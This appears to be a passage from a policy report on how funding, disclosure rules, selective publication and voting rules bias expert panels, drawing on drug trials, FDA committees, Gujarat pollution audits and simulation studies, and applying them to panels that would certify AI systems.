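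Sponsors can also act later, by choosing what to publish. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured this in psychiatric drugs. Companies tend to test drugs that work better against drugs that work worse, so part of the gap between sponsored and unsponsored trials may reflect real differences between the drugs rather than bias. Oostrom therefore compared trials of exactly the same drugs under different funders. Wyeth was the sole funder of fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of three trials that had other funding.

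Oostrom found that an antidepressant or antipsychotic looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial (0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). Its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39% to 67%. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients' age or severity of illness explained little of this. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and publication bias could account for most of it.

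This is biased production, and it helps explain the Cochrane result. Someone grading a published trial for quality cannot see the trials that the company chose not to publish. In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and the sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards. Other norms about openness changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. An AI regulator could still easily copy the rule by refusing to consider any evaluation that the developer had not registered before running it.

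Oostrom's estimates were larger when the comparison included only industry-funded trials, in which companies with opposing interests had paid to test the same drugs. One would expect this if funding from a rival makes a drug look worse, much as funding from its maker makes it look better. Most research on sponsorship concerns firms that want approval, but this result is a small piece of evidence that funding can also lead to false refusals.

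### Votes on drug committees

Panel members may have financial ties of their own, regardless of the research they review. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug advisory committees at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for voting the sponsor's way, compared with members who had no ties | p-value |
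|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Advisory board member for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

Suppose an untied member votes yes 60% of the time. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise that to 69%, and 4.97 would raise it to 88%. If all nine panel members were untied and voted independently, at least six would vote yes 48% of the time. Replacing one with someone from the sponsor's advisory board would raise this to 56%, and replacing three would raise it to 72%.

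Members with ties to several firms may have voted differently because approval helps one of their clients and hurts another, so their interests partly cancelled out. They may also be specialists whom every company wants to hire, and who therefore risk little by displeasing any one of them.

A ban on all ties would exclude this group, whose members voted much like those without ties and probably include many of the field's most experienced people. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, warning that a simple tally would lose "some good along with the bad". A narrower rule would exclude people who work for the sponsor alone, especially those who sit on its advisory boards.

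An AI regulator has two reasons to be cautious about adopting that rule. First, the odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 are both uncertain, and judging by their p-values, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Second, competing interests cancel only when the vote sets one firm against another. If a panel has to decide whether a widely used alignment method is good enough, every developer that relies on the method gains from a yes vote, so an expert paid by five of them has financial ties that all favor a yes.

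Other studies of the same committees suggest a weaker link. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval on the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, and a significant negative relation on a broader measure. Members' expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than conflicts did. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, found no link on the committee for gastrointestinal drugs, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

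None of these researchers could assign financial ties at random. A company presumably invites people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, so they might have voted for it without the fee. The FDA also bars some people with serious conflicts from voting, so the data leave out cases where the effect could be largest.

Rules about experts' ties to industry can also miss other committee members. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has focused less on the patient and consumer representatives on its committees, some of whom are active in groups that drug companies help fund. AI panels with seats for the public would have the same gap.

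### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment arrangements change what experts report comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plant chose and paid the auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

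The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to enter a new scheme, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
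- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the team subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. An auditor who matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

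Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants under the old scheme, without warning the auditors. The readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, differed clearly. The table shows how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Particulate readings just under the limit | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
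| According to the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old scheme falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new scheme cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them, as the auditors' 39% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once. They reported more pollution at plants in the new scheme, where the plant no longer chose or paid them and their work might be checked. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more truthfully, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

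The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because accurate reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator sent a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit.

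Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The study also covered only two years, and they acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might eventually have learned to collude. They estimate a cost of roughly $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per plant, but call these numbers far from definitive.

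### What would carry over to AI auditors

An AI regulator could copy most of the scheme's administration. It could assign evaluators by lot, pay them from a levy on developers and send a second team to repeat a sample of their tests. This would work best for tests with repeatable results. If an auditor reports that a system refused 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, someone else can send the same requests and count the refusals.

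Alignment is harder to check than chimney emissions. The engineers in Gujarat could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later, and the law had already set the limit. No instrument measures whether an AI system would pursue harmful aims in a situation nobody has tried. Two honest teams could disagree about the same system, and the regulator would have no third measurement to settle the disagreement.

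That makes accuracy pay risky. If the regulator paid auditors according to how closely their findings matched a second team's, an auditor who found a flaw the second team had missed would lose money. The safest way to earn the bonus would be to report what everyone else was likely to report, so the regulator would be paying for manufactured consensus. The regulator could limit accuracy pay to tests that others can repeat and pay a flat fee for everything else. It could also reward auditors for flaws they can demonstrate, though this would give them a reason to exaggerate minor ones.

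Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all trained to take standard measurements. The back-checkers came from colleges that never competed with them for the same plants. With only a handful of qualified AI evaluators, random assignment would change little, and the team checking an evaluation might well be a rival or future employer of the team that did it.

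### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is often the first remedy, and sometimes the only one, because asking experts to declare their interests costs almost nothing, while changing who pays takes legislation and money. A rule against concealment would have covered much of what the tobacco companies did, but disclosure can also make advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 participants were students, some acting as advisers and the rest as estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely before suggesting a value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away, read the suggestion and then made their own guess. They earned more for accurate guesses. One group of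 advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases a note in large type told the estimator about this incentive.

| Average per jar (true average value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
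| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their guesses became more scattered. They were less accurate and earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

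Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel justified in giving biased advice to a listener who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

The jars were not an ideal test because nearly everyone undervalued them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly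 and in the right direction, but advisers had again responded to disclosure by exaggerating more. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that further support both explanations.

People also find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warnings made no significant difference.

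Not all experiments reproduce this result, as Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure tends to succeed only when the experimenter makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has an interest in defending the original finding, but the objection is reasonable, because few experts with a conflict are lying, and a listener who trusts an expert's sincerity may see no need to discount the advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also warn that mandatory disclosure can make things worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

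Unlike the students guessing at coins, members of an AI panel would know the subject, hear from several advisers and have weeks to check what they heard. Even so, printing a dissenter's funders beside the dissent, as the Canadian tobacco committees could have done, probably won't lead readers to discount the dissent by the right amount. Disclosure can also help researchers measure funders' influence, a use the experiments did not test. Barnes and Bero could measure the tobacco industry's influence on reviews only because they could find out which authors had ties to it.

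### How large the effect is, and what causes it

The risk ratio associated with industry ties was about 7 for reviews of passive smoking and about 1.3 for drug and device studies. The difference may arise because tobacco companies were unusually determined, or because reviewers have more freedom than people running trials, whose protocols fix in advance what to count. If reviewers' greater freedom matters, funding should have more influence on verdicts that depend more on judgement. Judging whether an AI system is aligned is closer to a review than to a drug trial. Two fields are too few to establish that funding's influence follows this pattern.

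There is less evidence on whether funding causes these differences than on how large they are. Only the Gujarat trial and the laboratory experiments assigned conditions at random. The Gujarat trial changed monitoring as well as payment, so it cannot show what a central pool would achieve alone. Oostrom's comparison of drug trials is close to an experiment, and the main cause there was the choice of which trials to publish. A regulator who dealt only with experts' personal ties would not have changed that choice.

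These numbers come from tobacco, medicine, factories and coin jars, not from AI safety evaluations. A regulator could measure the effect of funding on AI evaluations by giving the same system to several teams, randomly choosing which ones the developer pays and which a public fund pays, and comparing their reports. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether the system is truly safe. Oostrom could test whether Effexor's reported effectiveness changed with the funder without knowing how well the drug really works. Over enough systems, a consistent gap between the two groups' reports would show that the payer matters, though not which group was right. Developers would have to give all the teams the same access, or the effect of unequal access could be mistaken for an effect of the money.

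## Simulations of selective evidence and selective funding

Nobody can observe how science in the 1950s would have developed without the tobacco companies, so philosophers have simulated scientific communities with and without an interested party. In an agent-based model, a programmer gives simulated people rules for learning and acting, then runs the program many times to see what they come to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* traces the method to studies of social segregation in the 1970s.

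### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, scientists choose between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%. In the tobacco case, B would stand for treating smoking as dangerous and A for ignoring the danger.

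Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while the rest use A and learn nothing new. All the scientists then revise their confidence based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure of B, or when none of them favours it.

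Policymakers run no tests but listen to some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, on average 25% confident in B. The scientists publish all their results, and nobody fakes any. The propagandist sees all of these results and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did worse than A.

Everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because B has only two possible success rates, the rule is simple here. Let the odds be the probability that B is better divided by the probability that it is worse. Then each study changes them as follows:

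new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

If a policymaker is 25% confident, a study with seven successes in ten trials would raise that confidence to 43%, while a study with four successes would lower it to 18%.

### How honest studies supply the propagandist

Even though B is better, some honest studies will show it succeeding less than half the time. If X is the number of successes in n trials, and n is even, the probability of such a result is

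P(X < n/2) = Σ (n choose i) × 0.55^i × 0.45^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to n/2 − 1.

The table applies this formula to a field of twenty scientists who are all testing B. The last column shows how many of them a policymaker must hear from directly for the full evidence to outweigh, on average, the propagandist's selection.

| Trials per study | Studies that show B below one half | Misleading studies per round | Scientists a policymaker must hear |
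|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.2% | 5.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 13.5% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.01 | 1 |

In the first row, another 23% of studies are ties, so barely half of all ten-trial studies correctly show more successes than failures. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, while a misleading one averages about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, or three more failures than successes. With 5.2 misleading studies a round, the propagandist can pass on about 16 more failures than successes.

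Suppose a policymaker who is 25% confident hears from ten of the twenty scientists. In an average round, they supply a surplus of ten successes, which would raise the policymaker's confidence to 71% without the propagandist. With the propagandist, confidence falls to 9% after one such round and to 1% after three.

Part of this effect comes from repetition, because the policymaker hears some misleading studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. A policymaker who recognised the repeats would need to hear from nine scientists instead of sixteen. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting from their simulations, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern stayed much the same.

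### When selective sharing works

The team tried many combinations of settings, with four to fifty scientists and up to 1,000 trials per study, and ran each combination 1,000 times. In many combinations, the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better while every scientist correctly settled on B. Without the propagandist, the policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. These results are averages that exclude the runs in which the scientists got the answer wrong, at most a tenth of the total.

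Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger, and when B's advantage was bigger. Adding scientists to the field did not always help, because they also produce more misleading studies for the propagandist to find. By the arithmetic above, a policymaker who hears ten scientists running ten-trial studies moves towards the truth when the field has twelve members and away from it when the field has thirteen. Dividing a fixed research budget among more scientists had a similar effect, since each ran a smaller study.

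The length of the scientific debate mattered too. Using this kind of model, the philosopher Kevin Zollman had found that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues take longer to agree but are more likely to be right, because an early run of bad luck doesn't sway everyone at once. But if the propagandist is winning, a longer debate gives them more time to spread misleading results. When studies had five trials and a 55% success rate, policymakers did better if the scientists were all connected and agreed quickly. With twenty trials and a 70% rate, policymakers did better if the scientists agreed slowly, since the honest evidence was outweighing the propaganda anyway. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake of Uncertain Science*, by Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, reports a model in which a highly connected scientific network also makes an unbiased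 public less likely to favour the correct theory.

### Small studies and balanced reporting

In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs studies of B and publishes only those that make B look worse than A. The effect of this strategy, called biased production, depends heavily on how the propagandist divides the budget among studies. The table shows what a budget of 1,000 trials yields on average when B's true rate is 55%.

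| How the propagandist divides 1,000 trials | Surplus of failures in the published studies |
|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of one trial | 450 |
| 100 studies of ten trials | 79 |
| 10 studies of 100 trials | 8 |
| One study of 1,000 trials | Almost none |

If the same 1,000 trials were published in full, they would show a surplus of 100 successes. No journal would print a study with one trial, but the simulations confirmed that the propagandist should always run the smallest studies that people will accept. In this version, adding scientists helps the policymakers, because the propagandist no longer uses the scientists' results.

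Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, at least when the field is large and the problem is hard, because it costs little and critics cannot dismiss the studies as industry work. They therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that universities stop rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish.

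A reporter with no stake in the answer can also slow learning. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. To model this rule, the team replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was policymakers' only source of information and who reported one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still tended to reach the truth, because the results that favour B are slightly stronger on average. But they never did better than with two results picked at random, and often did much worse. With ten-trial studies, the balanced pair provides only about a quarter as much evidence for B as a random pair.

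### How far to trust the model

The simulated policymakers apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but they never suspect that anyone has selected the evidence, even when a source has never reported a success for B. A real policymaker could discount such a source or read a review that pools every study. Weatherall and colleagues raise the possibility of adjusting for filtered evidence, but warn that some reasonable-looking rules for distrusting sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

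The policymakers also never ask the scientists what they believe. By the end of a run, every scientist is sure of B, so a poll would expose the deception.

The model has only one propagandist, and no opponent who shares the results most favourable to B. The outcome also depends on B's advantage being small. The link between smoking and lung cancer was strong, so few large studies would have missed it, and the model suggests that selective sharing should have worked poorly. Secondhand smoke probably fits the model better, because its effects are smaller and harder to detect.

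The team describes its model as realistic enough to show a process that could occur, and combines it with the historical record to argue that the tobacco campaign was an important cause of delay. This argument is reasonable but limited. The model shows that selection alone can mislead people who reason well. Like the archives, it cannot measure the delay, and it doesn't show how often selection works in real controversies.

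### Changing what the scientists believe

A poll of scientists would not help if the interested party had influenced the scientists too. *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds to the community a researcher whose results always lean towards the wrong answer and who never changes. The honest researchers keep learning from this colleague, so they never all settle on the truth. Holman and Bruner tested two remedies, one of which was to let researchers choose whom to trust. According to Weatherall and colleagues, honest researchers in that model did better when they were well connected to each other. Larger studies also helped, because a biased source is easier to spot when chance explains less of the variation.

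The later model in Holman and Bruner (2017), *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, has no corrupt researchers. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, so the drug is harmful. The researchers measure success in different ways, as cardiologists did when some counted extra heartbeats and others counted deaths. The simulation assigns each researcher a fixed method that makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is.

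A company then funds everyone whose method overstates the drug's effectiveness by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money lets them run more trials without changing their methods or beliefs, so their colleagues see more of their results. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing member with a probability proportional to the number of trials that member runs, so funded researchers' methods are also copied more often.

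Suppose twenty researchers each run 75 trials a round, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 25% chance of learning such a method. If the company pays for each of those five to run 20 extra trials, the chance rises to 30%, and with 100 extra trials each, it rises to 44%. Newcomers who learn such a method then also qualify for company funding.

In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to reach the right answer, and more funding lowered the chance further. The effect depends on differences in method, since a company can't select among researchers who all measure success in the same way. Variety of method made the right answer less likely even without the company, because some researchers' methods then favoured the worse option.

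Public funding can add to the bias if it rewards output. Holman and Bruner modelled an agency that supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials a round. Two researchers might each be able to run 60. If the company pays for 20 more by the one whose method favours the drug, that researcher reaches 80 and qualifies for public money too, while the other gets nothing. The agency's funding helped only when it ignored company-paid trials in deciding whom to support.

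Some real data fit these assumptions. *What, Me Worry?* (2021), a review of research on university-industry ties, reports that academics who work with companies tend to publish more, and that moderate involvement makes it easier to win public grants. But one study found that output falls once companies are involved in more than 30 to 40% of an academic's projects, and another found that heavy involvement damages reputation. The simulated researchers face no such limit. Scholars of research policy generally see these partnerships as good for science, but the review criticizes them for measuring the number of papers and the prestige of journals, which would be just as high if the conclusions were biased.

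### A company that has to learn whom to fund

*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) points out that the company in the 2017 model knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real company does. The paper replaces that company with a funder that uses reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program repeats the choices that have worked well. The funder chooses among 100 scientists over 400 rounds. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist whose last project favoured the industry and less likely to fund one whose project did not. Half the time it chooses at random to keep exploring.

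As the only funder, the company still often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and it could bring them to agree on the falsehood when their methods varied widely. When a second funder gave money at random, the scientists' methods had to vary more for the company to do the same damage. With random funding alone, every scientist ended up with the correct belief.

Two features of the program weaken this test. First, only funded scientists produce results, so the runs with the company alone include no independent research. The runs with both funders are more realistic. Second, the learning rate, which sets how much weight the funder gives a new result relative to its earlier estimate, is 1.05. In the standard formula this gives the earlier estimate a weight of −0.05, so the funder acts almost entirely on each scientist's latest result and retains little from earlier ones. Fernández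 Pinto and Fernández Pinto say the value seemed to affect only how long the program took to settle.

They suggest awarding some research money by lottery, after an initial quality check. Their model has no merit-based funder to compare with a lottery, so the case for lotteries rests partly on the 2017 result. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) also favours lotteries where experts truly disagree about which approach is promising. It notes that businesses fund 72% of American research and development, which limits what public agencies can correct, and proposes requiring companies to share their research.

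### Later models

In the models so far, evidence is a count of successes and failures, but real scientists often disagree about what a result means, as Wu and O'Connor acknowledge. Newer work tries to represent this. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2024) uses causal models to show that a company can mislead rational people with accurate, high-quality research on side questions, as tobacco companies did by funding work on other causes of lung disease. *Flooding the Zone* (Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl) simulates people who pour irrelevant information into a debate.

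Schöppl, in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025), gives 30 simulated scientists a hypothesis and nine pieces of evidence to discover. The hypothesis and evidence are linked in a causal network that all the scientists understand. When a quarter of them shared only the true findings that happened to mislead, the group's average error roughly doubled in the early and middle part of the run. Directing a quarter of them to the least informative questions did less harm. The scientists could eventually recover in both cases, because there were only nine facts to find and even the misleading agents helped the group find them all. But in the models of Weatherall's and Holman's teams, new misleading results never run out.

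Outright lying may be easier to resist. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, put one constant liar among 50 agents who gossip about each other's honesty. The liar did well when agents kept returning to familiar topics, but lost its influence when they chose topics at random. Each lie in that model has a 10% chance of being exposed, a risk that a propagandist who passes on only real studies doesn't face.

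### Selecting evidence that a system is safe

None of these teams simulated a panel that certifies AI, so applying their results to one is an inference, but the mathematics does not depend on which falsehood the interested party prefers. In the selective-sharing model, the policymakers end up nearly certain of something false. That is more than a cigarette company needed, but it is what a company seeking approval would want. Initial suspicion of the false claim does not help much. With the ten-trial figures above, an official who was 90% sure of the truth and heard from ten of twenty scientists would become more than 95% sure of the falsehood after only about five average rounds.

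Biased production would be simpler for an AI developer, which can run its own evaluations cheaply and as often as it likes. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system misbehaves in 10% of test sessions and a safe one in 1%. Each evaluation has ten sessions, and a system passes if it never misbehaves. A dangerous system will pass about 35% of evaluations and a safe one about 90%. If the developer of a dangerous system runs twenty evaluations and publishes only the passes, the panel sees about seven. A panel that began with even odds and took those seven for the whole record would conclude that the system was safe, with odds of about 790 to 1. If it had also seen the thirteen failures, it would have been almost certain that the system was dangerous.

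The seven reports could all be accurate, and repeating their evaluations might reveal nothing wrong. Registering evaluations in advance, as researchers do with drug trials, would alert the panel to the missing thirteen. Registration would not help if all the evaluations missed the same danger, because a dangerous system could then pass all twenty with no results withheld.

An opponent could use the same method to get a safe system refused. The safe system in this example fails about two evaluations in twenty. If the opponent ran twenty and published only the two failures, a panel that began with even odds would become 98% sure that the system was dangerous. A single failure is stronger evidence here than a single pass, so the opponent needs to publish fewer results, although it has to hide more.

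Industrial selection could affect who evaluates AI systems. Some evaluators might test a system for a day against a fixed list of requests, while others spend months trying to provoke bad behaviour. If developers hired mainly the quick evaluators, that group would complete more evaluations and train more newcomers, even if developers never influenced anyone's findings. A regulator that selected evaluators by experience would then choose mostly from that group, much as the simulated public agency rewarded researchers whose output the company had paid for.

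## Voting rules: theory and laboratory tests of veto, supermajority and roster control

Even when a panel has good evidence, its voting rule determines how many members an interested party must control to change the verdict. Suppose a panel has N members, approves an AI system if at least q of them vote yes, and otherwise refuses it. An interested party can force approval by controlling q members, or block it by controlling N − q + 1, because that leaves only q − 1 others who could vote yes.

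With N voters, the number of votes needed to force a false approval and the number needed to force a false refusal always add up to N + 1. Each vote added to the approval threshold therefore makes a false approval one vote harder to force and a false refusal one vote easier.

| Rule for a panel of 21 | Votes that force approval | Votes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 11 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 8 |
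| Four fifths | 17 | 5 |
| Unanimity | 21 | 1 |

A larger panel raises the total but doesn't help under every voting rule. Under unanimity, one vote blocks approval whether the panel has 21 members or 2,000. A rule that gives one named member a veto has the same weakness, and an attacker also knows whom to approach.

These counts are for a party that starts with no support. Usually some members will honestly agree with it, so it has to supply only the remaining votes it needs.

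### Changing who votes

Suppose the panel of 21 needs two thirds, or 14 votes, and 12 members honestly believe that a system is safe. The developer is two votes short. It gets approval if two sceptics change their minds or are replaced by supporters. It also gets approval if three sceptics are removed without being replaced, since 12 of 18 is exactly two thirds, or if six supporters are added, which makes 18 of 27.

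Suppose 15 members believe the system is safe, so it should pass with a vote to spare. An opponent can block certification by changing two votes, adding two doubters (15 of 23 is too few) or removing four supporters (11 of 17 is too few).

The numbers differ because the number of votes required depends on the panel's size. Each sceptic who leaves lowers that requirement by two thirds of a vote. Each supporter who joins adds one vote but raises the requirement by two thirds, for a net gain of a third. A sceptic who joins raises the requirement without adding a vote in favour, so adding sceptics is an efficient way to block. If the law instead fixed the requirement at 14 votes regardless of panel size, the most efficient methods would change.

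| Change to the panel | Needs two thirds of members | Needs 14 votes, whatever the panel's size |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, starting from 12 of 21: remove sceptics | 3 | Impossible |
| Approval, starting from 12 of 21: add friends | 6 | 2 |
| Refusal, starting from 15 of 21: remove supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Refusal, starting from 15 of 21: add doubters | 2 | Impossible |

Requiring a fixed number of votes for approval stops a developer's allies from winning by removing sceptics, but an official who wants a refusal need only leave seats empty. Fixing the number of seats as well would prevent anyone from adding members, though vacancies could still cause a refusal.

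No voting threshold is secure against someone who can appoint and dismiss members freely, as the health secretary did when he replaced the entire US vaccine committee. Under a unanimity rule, added supporters cannot outvote a doubter, but if 12 of 21 members are in favour, whoever controls the roster can make the vote unanimous by dismissing the other nine. The same person can force a refusal by adding one doubter to a panel that agrees.

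Drawing members by lot from a larger pool makes a panel harder to stack. If a regulator draws 21 people from a pool of 210, an attacker has to change 20 people in the pool to gain two seats on average. But the outcome then depends more on luck. If 60% of the pool believes a system is safe, a panel that needs a two-thirds vote will still approve it in about one draw out of three. Someone also has to decide who qualifies for the pool, and a rule like the EPA's ban on its own grant holders could bias its membership.

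### Experts who make the same mistakes

A large panel is useful mainly because its members' separate mistakes tend to cancel out. They cancel less if everyone relied on the same data or trained in the same few laboratories. When N experts each give an estimate of equal quality, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

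effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

For 40 experts with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 40 / 4.9, or about 8. Adding more experts of the same kind soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. Five independent experts would be worth more than 40 with a correlation of 0.25.

The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rough guide for votes. It still suggests how much a modest shared influence could matter. If 21 independent members are each right 70% of the time, a simple majority is wrong in 2.6% of cases. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the panel's effective size to seven, and a majority of seven such independent members would be wrong in about 13% of cases.

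Agreement among experts is a problem when their errors are correlated, but not when they agree because they have all understood the same sound evidence. The two cases can look the same from outside, which is the problem Miller's conditions are meant to solve.

An interested party can influence a panel's vote without approaching any member, by supplying a test or data set that all of them rely on. This happened to some extent in 1925, when the lead committee used the Ethyl Corporation's figure for how much lead stayed in the engine. Raising the voting threshold offers little protection, because a panel whose members all rely on one flawed test may well be unanimous.

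### Why a doubter might vote yes

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer use a model to show that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people than a majority rule would. A wrongful conviction in a trial is equivalent to a false approval in certification, so a unanimity requirement may not prevent false approvals as well as it seems to.

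The argument also applies to a panel that certifies AI systems. Suppose approval needs all 21 votes, each member's private assessment is right 70% of the time, and nobody discusses the case before voting. If one member's assessment points to danger, this doubter's vote makes a difference only if the other 20 all vote yes, because otherwise the panel refuses anyway. If all 20 do vote yes, and each is following their own assessment, the odds that the system is safe are (7/3)^19, or about ten million to one, counting the doubter's own assessment. A doubter who cares only about the right verdict should therefore vote yes.

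If every doubter reasoned this way, yes votes would carry no information, and the argument would collapse. In equilibrium, doubters vote yes with some probability s that leaves them exactly indifferent. If safety and danger are equally likely beforehand, and both errors equally bad, s satisfies

(0.3 / 0.7) × [(0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s)]^(N − 1) = 1.

The bracket compares how often a member votes yes on a safe system with how often a member votes yes on a dangerous one. Solving for s gives these results under unanimity:

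| Members | Doubters who vote yes | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 21 | 90% | 22% | 47% |

A simple majority of the 21 would make each error only 2.6% of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as the group grows, the rates of both errors shrink towards zero under any rule requiring a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

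The result depends heavily on how cautious the members are. With 21 members who would each approve only when at least 90% sure that the system was safe, the same equations give false approvals in 0.5% of cases and false refusals in 88%. This is roughly what most people would expect from unanimity, and a safety panel might well be that cautious.

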